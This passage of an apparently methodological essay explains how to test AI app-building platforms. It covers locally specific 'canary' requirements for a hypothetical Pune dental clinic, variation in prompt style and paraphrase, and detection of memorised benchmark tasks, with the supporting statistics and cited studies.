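A stock solution reproduces the defaults of the most common training examples. If most of the booking apps in a model's training data came from American tutorials, an app built on that pattern probably requires a first and a last name, separates thousands with commas and runs its yearly reports from January to December. These defaults suit a dentist in Ohio, so a test set there cannot distinguish a platform that worked from the request from one that reproduced the tutorials. If the test places the dentist in a country where the accounting year starts in April, the two platforms produce different reports.

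Language models lean toward American defaults. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. The questions didn't name a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the US answer, although that answer matched the local one only 26% of the time.

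Many of those responses would do little harm. In 17.5% of all responses the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, while in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one. Software can less easily include both answers, because an annual report has to start on one date. Models also showed a stronger American bias after they were trained to follow instructions, and app-building platforms depend on models with that training.

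Models show a similar pattern with money. According to *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), models given no instruction about currency gave financial figures in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. In August 2025, the programming site Invent with Python published one programmer's informal list of small programs that ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong. A request for pinball produced Pong, and the shapeless blobs of a lava lamp came out as perfect circles. Newer models may do better, but the mistakes are relevant here because each program was a common one that resembled the request.

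An arbitrary requirement, such as purple ink on every third invoice, would also expose a stock solution, but real customers need local rules. Missing one is therefore a defect whatever the cause, and the platform's makers can't dismiss it as a trick. Testers can also look these rules up, and they have many countries to choose from.

### Details that platforms lose

In *SWE-WebDevBench*, Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi (2026) judged app-building platforms as if each were a hired software agency. They tested six platforms in each of three domains, using 25 primary and 43 diagnostic metrics. The metrics cover product management, engineering and operations, for both new apps and changes to existing ones. The apps were either business software with several user roles or products built around AI.

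The platforms tended to reduce detailed business requirements to oversimplified technical plans, which the researchers call a specification bottleneck. Polished interfaces often hid missing or broken back ends. No platform scored above 60% on engineering quality or above 65% on security, where the target was 90%. Scores for handling simultaneous use were as low as 6%.

The bottleneck is the finding most relevant to canary requirements. An oversimplified plan can easily leave out a detail like a client's remark about when the financial year starts, and a check on that detail would reveal the omission even when the app looks finished.

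Three domains per platform is a small sample, and the researchers describe their results as observations that need larger replication. One of them has said the benchmark covers platforms "like ourselves" as well as Replit and Lovable, so its makers have a commercial interest in how platforms compare. They have released the benchmark, so others can repeat the test. The results are from May 2026 and may already be out of date.

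### Writing canaries for a clinic in Pune

Suppose a dental clinic in Pune, India, wants an app for bookings and bills. The rules this invented clinic follows are real. Its manager writes that bills should show amounts "the way we write them in India", that some patients have only one name, and that the accountant wants yearly reports for the Indian financial year.

| Local rule | Likely stock result | Check |
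|---|---|---|
| A comma comes before the last three digits and then after every two, as in ₹1,25,000. | ₹125,000 | Bill a patient for 125,000 rupees and read the total on the invoice and in the yearly report. |
| A patient may have a single name. | The form demands a surname, or the invoice reads "Lakshmi undefined". | Register a patient as "Lakshmi", find her by search and print her invoice. |
| The financial year starts on 1 April. | The report runs from January to December. | Enter payments dated 31 March and 1 April 2026. The report for 2026–27 must contain only the second. |

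The first step is to find rules like these, which real clients in the place follow and which contradict a common default. The rules should also be easy to implement. Browsers already group digits the Indian way if the programmer sets the locale to "en-IN", and making a surname optional is a small change. If a system misses such a rule, that suggests the request had no effect on that part of the app, rather than that the system lacked the skill.

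Next, someone who knows the place has to confirm the rule. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) recruited five people per region, chosen by nationality and where they had lived before the age of 18, and kept a question only if at least four of them agreed on an answer. Reviewers could also reply that no option was correct or that they didn't know, so they didn't have to guess. For *Cultivar* (2026), a translation benchmark with original and localised versions of each item, a language model drafted the localised versions, and people who live or have lived in the place accepted, edited or rejected each one. A vote among residents suits customs such as greetings, but one local accountant and the official rule are better evidence for the clinic's financial year.

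Skipping this step can produce nonsense. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), an audit of cultural adaptations by language models, warns that a replacement can look right on its own but make no sense in context. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025), which adapted maths problems for several countries, contains an example. In the original problem, two people sell boxes of chocolate bars door to door. In the Pakistani version, they sell boxes of sai bhaji, a dish of stewed spinach and lentils, and the reader must work out how many sai bhaji are in a box.

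The request must then state the rule or give a competent developer enough information to infer it. The clinic's manager, for example, states that some patients have only one name. With the phrase "Indian financial year", the developer has to infer the date, and any accountant in India would expect them to look it up. (Whether it is ever fair to score a rule the client left unstated is a separate question.) The rule should appear once, in the client's own words, where a client would naturally mention it. A heading such as "Special local requirements" would reveal the trap to the system.

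The check needs as much care as the rule. A test bill of ₹45,000 would be useless, because Indian and Western digit grouping look the same below 100,000. The check should accept harmless variants such as "Rs 1,25,000.00". If an AI agent does the scoring, as in Vibe Code Bench, it needs the exact expected result, because it may have the same American defaults as the system under test. That benchmark allows one failed step in ten, so the canary should be a separate workflow.

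Before using the canary requirement, the tester tries it on stock solutions, such as a few public templates and some apps that platforms build from the bare request "a booking and billing app for a dental clinic". Most of these should fail to meet it. An app that a developer builds from the full request should meet it. If it doesn't, the requirement is probably badly worded.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) used a related filter for a Saudi dialect benchmark. They tried each question on a model in a fresh session and revised or dropped the question if the answer was perfect. This saves effort on easy questions but lowers scores by design, perhaps most for the screening model. A canary author can avoid this by screening only against stock solutions and never dropping a canary because a good system met it.

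Finally, the tester needs spare canary requirements. For example, the Pune clinic might open from ten to one and from five to nine, so the app must not offer an appointment at three in the afternoon.

### How much three canaries can show

Suppose a stock solution meets each of the three canaries with probability 0.3, by luck or because its template happens to fit, and a system that works from the request meets each with probability 0.9. If the results are independent, the stock solution meets all three with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, and the system that works from the request does so with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

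| Canaries met | Probability for a stock solution | Probability for an attentive system | Attentive ÷ stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.729 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.243 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.027 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

If a tester starts with even odds that the app came from an attentive system, three passes raise that probability to 96%. Two passes and a miss raise it only to 56%, which is little evidence either way. One pass or none points strongly to a stock solution.

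The two probabilities are assumptions, but the tester can replace them with estimates from pilot runs. If 9 of 30 stock apps meet a canary, the estimate for the lower probability is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.08. To estimate the higher one, the tester can give the request to several human developers and count how many of their apps meet the canary.

Independence is the weaker assumption. A platform might have an "India" setting that fixes the commas and the financial year together, in which case the two canaries amount to little more than one. A simple model shows the cost. Let $p$ be the chance of meeting a single canary. With probability $c$, one common cause decides all three results together, and otherwise they are independent. Then $c$ is also the correlation between any two results, and

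$$P(\text{all three met}) = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^3.$$

With $c = 0$, three passes favour the attentive system by 27 to 1. The ratio falls to about 9 at a correlation of 0.2 and to 5 at 0.5. At full correlation it is 3, the same as for a single canary.

So the canaries should fail for different reasons. In the Pune example, the commas and the financial year both follow from the country, while the single name depends on how the form checks its input. The split opening hours could usefully replace one of the first two, because no country setting supplies them. Placing canaries in apps for different countries also helps, since an Indian setting won't help with an app for a clinic in Peru.

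### What happens to scores when the setting changes

Most of the evidence on cultural setting comes from school mathematics. Karim and colleagues rewrote 1,198 problems from GSM8K for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They replaced 54 types of local reference, such as names, foods and places, but kept the numbers and operations the same. They then ran 14 models three times on each problem and counted it as solved only if all three answers were right. Accuracy fell by between 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.9% for Llama 3.1-8B. The drops for Claude and Mistral Saba were mostly not statistically significant. Mistral Saba, whose training data includes text from the Middle East and South Asia, did better on the Pakistani problems than some larger models.

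*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) adapted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems for India, China, Korea, Japan and a group of African countries, and tested six models with five prompt styles. On average, Llama 3.1-8B lost 13 points on the African version and 8.7 on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B held roughly steady, with a gain of 1.3 points on the Chinese version.

One of their examples is weak evidence that memorisation was partly responsible. Mixtral-8x7B correctly worked out how many hours a boy called Jim spends on television and reading in four weeks. When the boy was called Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, the model left out that he does this three times a week. The activities were still television and reading, which were no less familiar than before. The model may have learned the published problem, including the name Jim, though one example that the researchers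 picked can't establish that.

Poor adaptations probably also explain part of the drops. Karim and colleagues report that models often miscalculated when "jija" replaced "wife" in the Pakistani problems. In Urdu a jija is a sister's husband, so a model could have failed because the problem no longer made sense. Tomar and colleagues' three reviewers, all computer science students of Indian origin, checked the Korean, Japanese, Chinese and African versions as well as the Indian one.

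Karim and colleagues also sorted 18,887 wrong answers by type. Misread currencies and family relationships made up only 8.5%, and ordinary errors of reasoning or arithmetic made up 89%. But their count includes wrong answers to the original American problems, so it doesn't isolate the errors that the new setting caused.

The two studies show that setting had a modest effect on models that are now old, and almost none on the strongest of them. A canary requirement should have a larger effect because its local detail changes what counts as correct. A model can ignore the local detail in the maths problems and still get the sum right, but a platform that ignores the Indian financial year produces the wrong report. A current model could therefore solve every version of GSM8K and still fail the clinic task.

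There is little direct evidence about software. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) cites a survey of Spanish-speaking developers, who found that AI coding tools can handle local naming conventions and non-English code elements poorly. Some developers lost trust in the tools or rejected their suggestions. A survey of this kind can't measure how often finished apps break local rules, so testers have to find that out in their own pilot runs.

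### When a miss may only show ignorance

A system might miss a canary because it knows too little about the place, and such a miss would not be evidence of stock solutions or overfitting. Current models have such gaps. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues asked four models from 2026 about 31 Saudi expressions and customs, and native speakers scored the answers. Kimi K3 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. These figures exaggerate the general level of ignorance, because the researchers removed easy questions, subtracted points for errors and chose matters that a routine web search would not settle. India's financial year is easy to look up, but a tester who builds a canary on an obscure custom will end up measuring knowledge of that custom.

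Models also often fail to use local facts they have learned. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o, asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. The researchers tested seven models with questions in a local language and with English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models usually scored more than 10 points higher when the question stated the country. The difference was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 points for Gemma 2 27B.

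As a control, the tester repeats the test with the rule stated in full. For the clinic, the request would read: "Each yearly report runs from 1 April to 31 March. A payment on 31 March 2026 belongs to 2025–26, and a payment on 1 April 2026 belongs to 2026–27." This version requires no knowledge of India. If the platform now produces the right report, it failed the first time because it lacked the rule or didn't connect it with the request. If the report still starts in January, missing knowledge of India can't explain the failure.

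Two simple additions make the result clearer. If the underlying model is accessible, the tester can ask it when the Indian financial year starts. A correct answer means that the knowledge was available and the platform didn't apply it. The tester can also ask the platform for the report function alone, with the full rule. If the platform writes that correctly but drops the rule from the complete app, the problem lies in how it builds whole apps.

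There is some evidence that stating formatting rules explicitly helps models follow them. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five models small enough to run on ordinary computers on converting numbers, dates and times to local formats. Putting the formatting rules in the prompt improved accuracy significantly over plain translation. These formats matter because an English reader takes 123.456 to mean a little over 123, while a German reader takes it to mean over 123 thousand.

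A single pair of runs proves little, since the same platform can produce different apps from the same request. With many pairs, McNemar's test, which both maths studies used, shows whether the longer wording helps. Let $b$ be the number of requests on which only the full version passes and $c$ the number on which only the short version passes. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

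Suppose a tester runs 40 requests both ways, and 14 pass only with the full rule while 2 pass only with the short one. The statistic is $12^2/16 = 9$, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if the wording made no difference. Ignorance of the rules, or failure to infer them, would then account for a good share of the misses on this platform. The tester would look for stock solutions among the requests that fail both ways.

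For another comparison, the same request can include an unusual requirement that takes no cultural knowledge. For example, the clinic might want every invoice number to start with the letter D. A platform that meets such requirements but misses the local ones probably has a gap in its knowledge, while one that misses both is probably not following the request closely.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when the question named the country, more accurate models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors consisted of the US answer. Among models with over 70% accuracy, the correlation was 0.64. So when a strong model gets a local rule wrong, it is more likely than a weak model to have defaulted to the US answer, which should make its errors easier to interpret.

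Even a persistent miss doesn't show where the default came from. The platform's makers may have tuned a template to a benchmark, or the pattern may be very common in the training data. The clinic's manager gets the wrong report either way, but a tester who wants to blame the miss on benchmark overfitting needs to compare it with results on fresh tasks.

### Passes without reading the rule

A pass can also mislead. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly narrowed the gap between stated and unstated context. The word "Pune" could therefore trigger Indian conventions, including the right comma placement, even if the sentence about amounts had no effect. Chiu and colleagues tested association alone on four-option questions about local customs. Choosing the option whose wording was closest in meaning to the country's name, without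 using the question, gave 40% correct answers, against 25% for random guessing.

To check for this, the tester deletes the canary sentence from the request and keeps everything else, including the city. If the app meets the rule about as often without the sentence as with it, the canary no longer shows whether the platform used the request. Apps are less likely to meet a rule without the sentence when the country's name does not suggest that rule, as with the clinic's split opening hours.

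Smaller places can help for the same reason. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers in Spanish favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A Honduran rule that differs from the Mexican one would catch a system that follows the most common pattern among Spanish-speaking countries. But a model may also fail because it lacks information about Honduras, so such canaries depend more on the control with the rule spelled out.

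### How publication wears a canary out

Once the Pune canaries are public, a platform's makers can add a short instruction to their harness to use Indian commas, make the surname optional and start the financial year in April for clients in India. The stock solution's chance of meeting each canary might then rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Three passes would be as likely from a stock solution as from an attentive system, so the likelihood ratio would drop from 27 to 1.

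This can happen without the makers intending it. Discussions of the benchmark can enter the training data, and a model can learn the canaries from them. Spiesberger and colleagues showed with reworded test items that a developer's usual filters would miss most paraphrases. Indian clinics do benefit from the change, so for them the gain extends beyond the benchmark. But the canary no longer works as a test, because a platform can now meet the requirement without using the request.

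Keeping the list private only delays this, because a company with a closed platform can see the requests testers send, even if it never sees the checks. A tester with twelve canaries who uses three per round has enough for four rounds, and can publish each set after retiring it so that readers can judge how good the test was. Also running the request without the canary sentence in every round shows when a canary wears out early.

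New canaries should change more than the amount and the Indian city, since a model that has learned the Pune set may also pass those variants. A better successor keeps part of the pattern and changes the rest. For example, a clinic in Dhaka, Bangladesh, groups digits the same way, but the financial year there starts on 1 July. A platform that has only learned to start the financial year in April for South Asian clinics will place the commas correctly but get the financial-year report wrong.

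## Varying how the request is written

New canaries change what a request asks for, but the requests in a benchmark usually sound alike. In Vibe Code Bench, for instance, they are all written in the voice of a user who cannot program. Developers who tune a harness on such requests may fit it to the wording. The harness might treat every bullet point as a feature to build, but miss a feature that a customer mentions halfway through a long paragraph. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a similar risk in bug-fixing, where developers often tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench and can overfit to it without meaning to.

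To test for this, an evaluator writes the same task in several ways. If the score falls when the facts stay the same, part of the usual score depended on the wording. The evaluator can change three things:

- **Surface format** is the layout, such as bullet points or paragraphs, capital letters, and the order of the requirements. In a multiple-choice test it includes the order and labels of the options.
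- **Paraphrase** replaces the words and sentence structure but keeps the same general manner.
- **Prompt style** is the manner itself. A client might send a formal specification, a chatty message or a terse note, in technical or everyday vocabulary.

Most published studies change the request's format or paraphrase its text, usually in short-answer quizzes. Customers of an app-building platform probably differ more in style, but few studies have varied style while keeping the facts fixed.

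### Writing one request in several styles

Suppose a bicycle workshop wants an app to track repairs. The tester first lists every requirement the app must meet, perhaps twenty in all. These include texting the owner when a repair is ready and letting only the manager change prices.

| Style | How the two facts might appear |
|---|---|
| Formal specification | The system shall send an SMS to the owner when a repair's status changes to "ready". Only users with the manager role may edit prices. |
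| Chatty message | People keep ringing to ask if their bike is done, so could it text them when it's ready? And please don't let anyone but me change the prices. I'm the manager. |
| Terse note | text owner when bike ready. only manager edits prices |

The tester writes each version directly from the list of facts, because a terse note based on the chatty message would also lack anything the chatty message had left out. A second person then reads each version without seeing the list and writes down the facts it contains. Comparing the two lists shows both omissions and additions. Additions are a particular risk in technical versions, which can easily include advice on how to build the app.

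Small changes in wording can also change the task. In *Vibe Coding Ate My Homework*, Barbour (2026) wanted a program that generates random letters and sorts them. One version of the request began "Given a string made up of 12 random letters", and the model Mistral wrote a program that asked the user to type the letters in. That is a reasonable reading of "given", so the failure is weak evidence about Mistral's sensitivity to style.

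Language models can write and check many versions cheaply, but some rewrites fail the check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between values, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts. Judges checked that each rewrite kept the same meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording, and 262 passed. A model may also make requests easier by smoothing out the odd phrasing of real customers, so people should write at least some of the versions.

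Next, the tester decides which tasks to run in which style. Running every task in every style gives the cleanest comparison, but a single app in Vibe Code Bench can take five hours. If the budget allows only one style per task, the tester assigns the styles at random. Otherwise the chatty requests might mostly ask for games and the formal ones for accounting tools, and a difference between the two kinds of app would look like an effect of style.

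Finally, the tester repeats each run with the wording unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that rerunning the same prompt tests whether a result is repeatable, while changing the wording tests whether it is robust. The tester needs both, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same request.

### Mean, worst style and spread

Let $S_k$ be the score in style $k$, with $K$ styles in all. Three numbers summarise the results:

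$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_k S_k, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_k S_k - \min_k S_k.$$

Suppose a platform scores 78 on formal specifications, 74 on chatty messages and 61 on terse notes. Its mean is 71, its worst-style score is 61 and its spread is 17. A benchmark that used only formal specifications would have given it 78.

The plain mean suits a buyer whose staff use all three styles equally. If instead 60% of requests are terse notes and the rest are split evenly between the other two styles, the expected score is $0.6 \times 61 + 0.2 \times 78 + 0.2 \times 74 = 67$. The worst-style score matters more to a company that can't control how its customers write.

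Terse notes might be harder for any developer, so a large spread alone doesn't prove overfitting. Comparing systems helps show whether the difficulty is shared. If a rival scores 72, 71 and 68 on the same requests, the first platform leads by 6 points on formal specifications and trails by 7 on terse notes, so its lead depends on the formal style. If the public benchmark also uses that style, tuning to the benchmark could plausibly explain the lead, though customers who write formal specifications would still benefit.

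Chance also produces some spread, and repeat runs show how much. Here the tester ran the same set of tasks four times in each style:

| Style | Scores in four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | 74, 82, 80, 76 | 78 |
| Chatty message | 70, 75, 79, 72 | 74 |
| Terse note | 57, 65, 62, 60 | 61 |

The requests within a row are identical, so only chance can explain the differences. The standard deviation within rows is about 3.7 points. Averaging four runs halves that to 1.8, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.6. The 4-point gap between formal and chatty requests is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The 17-point gap between formal requests and terse notes is more than six standard errors.

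Even if style made no difference, the highest and lowest of the three averages would differ by about 3 points on average. With one run per style, the difference would be about 6 points, and a tester could by chance have seen 74 for formal requests and 79 for chatty ones.

Randomly assigning one style to each task adds another source of chance variation, because one style may get easier tasks. With 50 pass-or-fail tasks per style and a true score of 71% in every style, the expected spread is about 11 points. Rerunning the same tasks in the same styles does not remove the variation caused by the assignment. The tester can reduce it by adding more tasks or by swapping the styles between tasks in the next round.

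As a tester adds styles, the worst score can only fall and the spread can only grow, so neither is comparable between tests that used different sets of styles. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing at least the exact template, the settings for generating answers, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results.

### What formatting and paraphrase did to older models

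The best-known early measurements of spread come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's tool, FormatSpread, generates prompt layouts that differ only in details such as capital letters, the separator between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. It then estimates the best and worst accuracy across these layouts within a fixed computing budget. It uses half the budget to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst, giving more test questions to layouts that are doing well so far in the first search and badly in the second.

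Sclar and colleagues tested ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction training. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different one.

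Paraphrases had similar effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024, with over 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing changed the models' scores and their ranking.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) found more stable rankings. The researchers tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions when the wording changed. Most scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, 5 stayed about the same and 1 improved. But Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

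That agreement is weak evidence about two leading systems a few points apart, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%. Almost any reasonable test would put most of such a varied group in the right order.

Lunardi and colleagues also suspected that memorisation raised scores on the original wording, because the drop seemed to affect more models on older benchmarks. But with only six benchmarks, the correlation of −0.33 was not statistically significant.

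### Whether the sensitivity is real

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A simple scoring program may look for an exact pattern or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers. If rewording the request leads the model to give the right answer in a different form, the program can mark it wrong.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared scoring by a program with scoring by a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program scored the answers. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to 0.5 points with the language model as judge. For the four open models, the average correlation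 between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the program already recognised equivalent forms of an answer, the rankings were equally stable under both methods, so a better program can solve the problem without an AI judge.

This is strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the earlier results. But Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers count this as high agreement, but the verdict on more than a quarter of the questions changed with the template.

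An average score can stay the same while individual results change. Suppose a system is given three tasks, each written in three styles, and fails a different task in each style. It scores 67% in every style, so the spread between styles is zero, but it doesn't pass any task in all three styles. A customer who cares about one app may find that inconsistency more worrying than a low average.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that captures such changes. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ for the question and $P$ for the wording, they split the variance of the results:

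$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term is variation between easy and hard questions, and the second is variation between wordings of the same question. A question that a model gets right in every wording, or wrong in every wording, adds nothing to the second term, while one it gets right in half the wordings adds the most. In the three-task example, all the variance is in the second term. Romanou and colleagues found that this term accounted for up to half the variance for some models, but they ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes any chance differences between runs.

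Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much larger effects even with a language model as judge. They tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% when it had to solve every wording of a problem.

A problem counts toward the 38.2% only if the model gets every one of its rewordings right, so the figure is not a worst-style score. A model that failed just over 4% of rewordings at random would score about the same. The measure also largely explains the finding that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4.

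The failures weren't purely random, however. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was turned into a series of smaller questions and 11.7% when white space was added, and the changes that caused the most failures were largely the same across models. Some of these changes may have made the problems harder or dropped a fact. Phi-4's response to one rewritten problem was that it didn't have enough information to solve it. Only language models checked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues have not compared those checks with human ones.

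Stronger models are mostly less sensitive to paraphrase, but they aren't less sensitive to every kind of change. The table shows some of Romanou and colleagues' results for two commercial models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop in score, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst variant for that type of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
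|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing errors, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost unaffected by paraphrase but lost several points to typos, which customers often make. GPT-5 ran with very little reasoning, so its drops may be larger than most users would see. Neither model is current. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. In the more recent *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, four models answered each original and each paraphrase four times, and paraphrasing did not reliably shift their choices. That study concerned values, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

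Testers should then check the scoring first when a strong model's score drops sharply after a simple paraphrase. Tests of finished apps avoid some of this problem because a browser agent clicks through the app, so the wording of the model's reply doesn't matter. But automatic scoring can also distort the results of coding tests. Barbour wrote five small Python tasks at three levels of technical detail and gave them to four locally run models. The automatic scorer passed 85% of the programs from everyday requests, 80% from more descriptive ones and 55% from technical ones. After Barbour checked the verdicts by hand, the pass rates were 90%, 89.5% and 80%.

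Scoring errors accounted for two-thirds of the 30-point spread. The scorer may have rejected correct programs because irrelevant data had leaked into the file it was checking. The remaining difference, 18 passes out of 20 versus 16, is too small to show that technical language lowers the pass rate.

### Requests as people write them

Real requests differ from benchmark requests in content as well as style. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal. 88% of the real requests only stated the problem, sometimes with a few incidental details, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements.

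*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), an earlier project by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, used patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite benchmark tasks the way users might phrase them. Kim and colleagues point out that those rewrites changed several properties at once, so it is difficult to tell whether a change in the score comes from style or from missing information.

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of casual wording from the effect of missing information. They sorted the sentences of each problem statement by the kind of information they contained, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in a casual style without changing code or error messages. They then left out some kinds of information to make several versions of each of 381 tasks. All versions of a task had the same correct fix. Seven models attempted each task three times in each condition.

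When the requests were short and casual like the real ones, the share of tasks the models solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. But when four of the models got casual requests that kept all the original information, their average score did not change on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on new features. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Leaving out one kind of information, what the software should do once the bug is fixed, lowered scores on bug fixes by 8 points.

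So the tester's list of facts matters, because if the terse notes in the worked example had left out a few expected behaviours, the platform could have scored 61 for that reason alone. Testers can deliberately include vague requests and let the system ask questions about them, but they should report those results separately from the effects of style. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest coding models of the time, which may be better at inferring missing details.

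Evidence on whole apps is weaker. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu et al., 2026) uses 1,572 real requests for web apps, collected from a week of traffic on a company's AI service. Human experts, with help from a language model, classed 683 as technical, 724 as colloquial, 105 as based on an analogy and 60 as role-play. They also prepared a checklist of what each app should contain. Twelve models and two agents built the apps. The researchers combined 24 quality measures into one score, given as a percentage of a standard deviation above or below average.

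Colloquial requests averaged +1.14%, technical ones −0.72%, role-play −0.89% and analogies −1.75%. These differences are tiny compared with the gap of more than 50 points between the best and worst models. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to ordinary language, but the requests in each style were for different apps, and people who write technical requests may want harder apps.

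The same benchmark scored vague requests higher (+5.98%) than clear ones (−0.02%). Liu and colleagues explain that a vague request gives the model more freedom and the scorer fewer details to mark as missing. Scoring the terse version of the bicycle app against a shorter checklist would likewise make a model seem to do better on it, so every style needs the same checks. The requests in WebCoderBench are still a valuable record of how customers write, but the company's legal restrictions keep them private, which also makes them less likely to leak into training data.

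### A memorised task in new words

Rewording the request can't expose a system that recognises the task from other cues. In SWE-bench, for example, a model may have seen the repository and the fix many times in training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first checked what models remembered by having human experts reveal parts of each bug report to a model that had no access to the code. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced specific details it had not yet been shown, such as the name of the file to fix. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

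The researchers then changed different parts of the tasks. In one condition, they reworded only the bug report. In another, they kept the bug the same but renamed the repository's files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names. The researchers also tried reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

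| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Repository renamed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Renaming lowered all three models' scores by at least 6 points. A tester who had only reworded the reports would have missed this and concluded that the scores were sound. In one Django task, the agent found the right fix both times, but needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the changed code.

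New names might also make code harder to understand for a model that had never seen it. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the changes and the same number without them. That supports memorisation as the explanation, although 19 tasks are too few to rule out a small increase in difficulty.

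A model may recognise the app in an app-building test, even though there is no repository to recognise. If it has memorised a habit tracker, it can reproduce it from a specification, a chatty message or a terse note, because any version that keeps all the facts describes the same app. The model might score 90 in every style but 60 on a new app of equal difficulty. The spread across styles would be zero, so it would not reveal the 30-point benchmark-specific gain.

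A platform that expands every request into a detailed plan can also reduce the spread in its scores across different wordings without getting better at apps it has never built.

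## Writing checks that require understanding of the code

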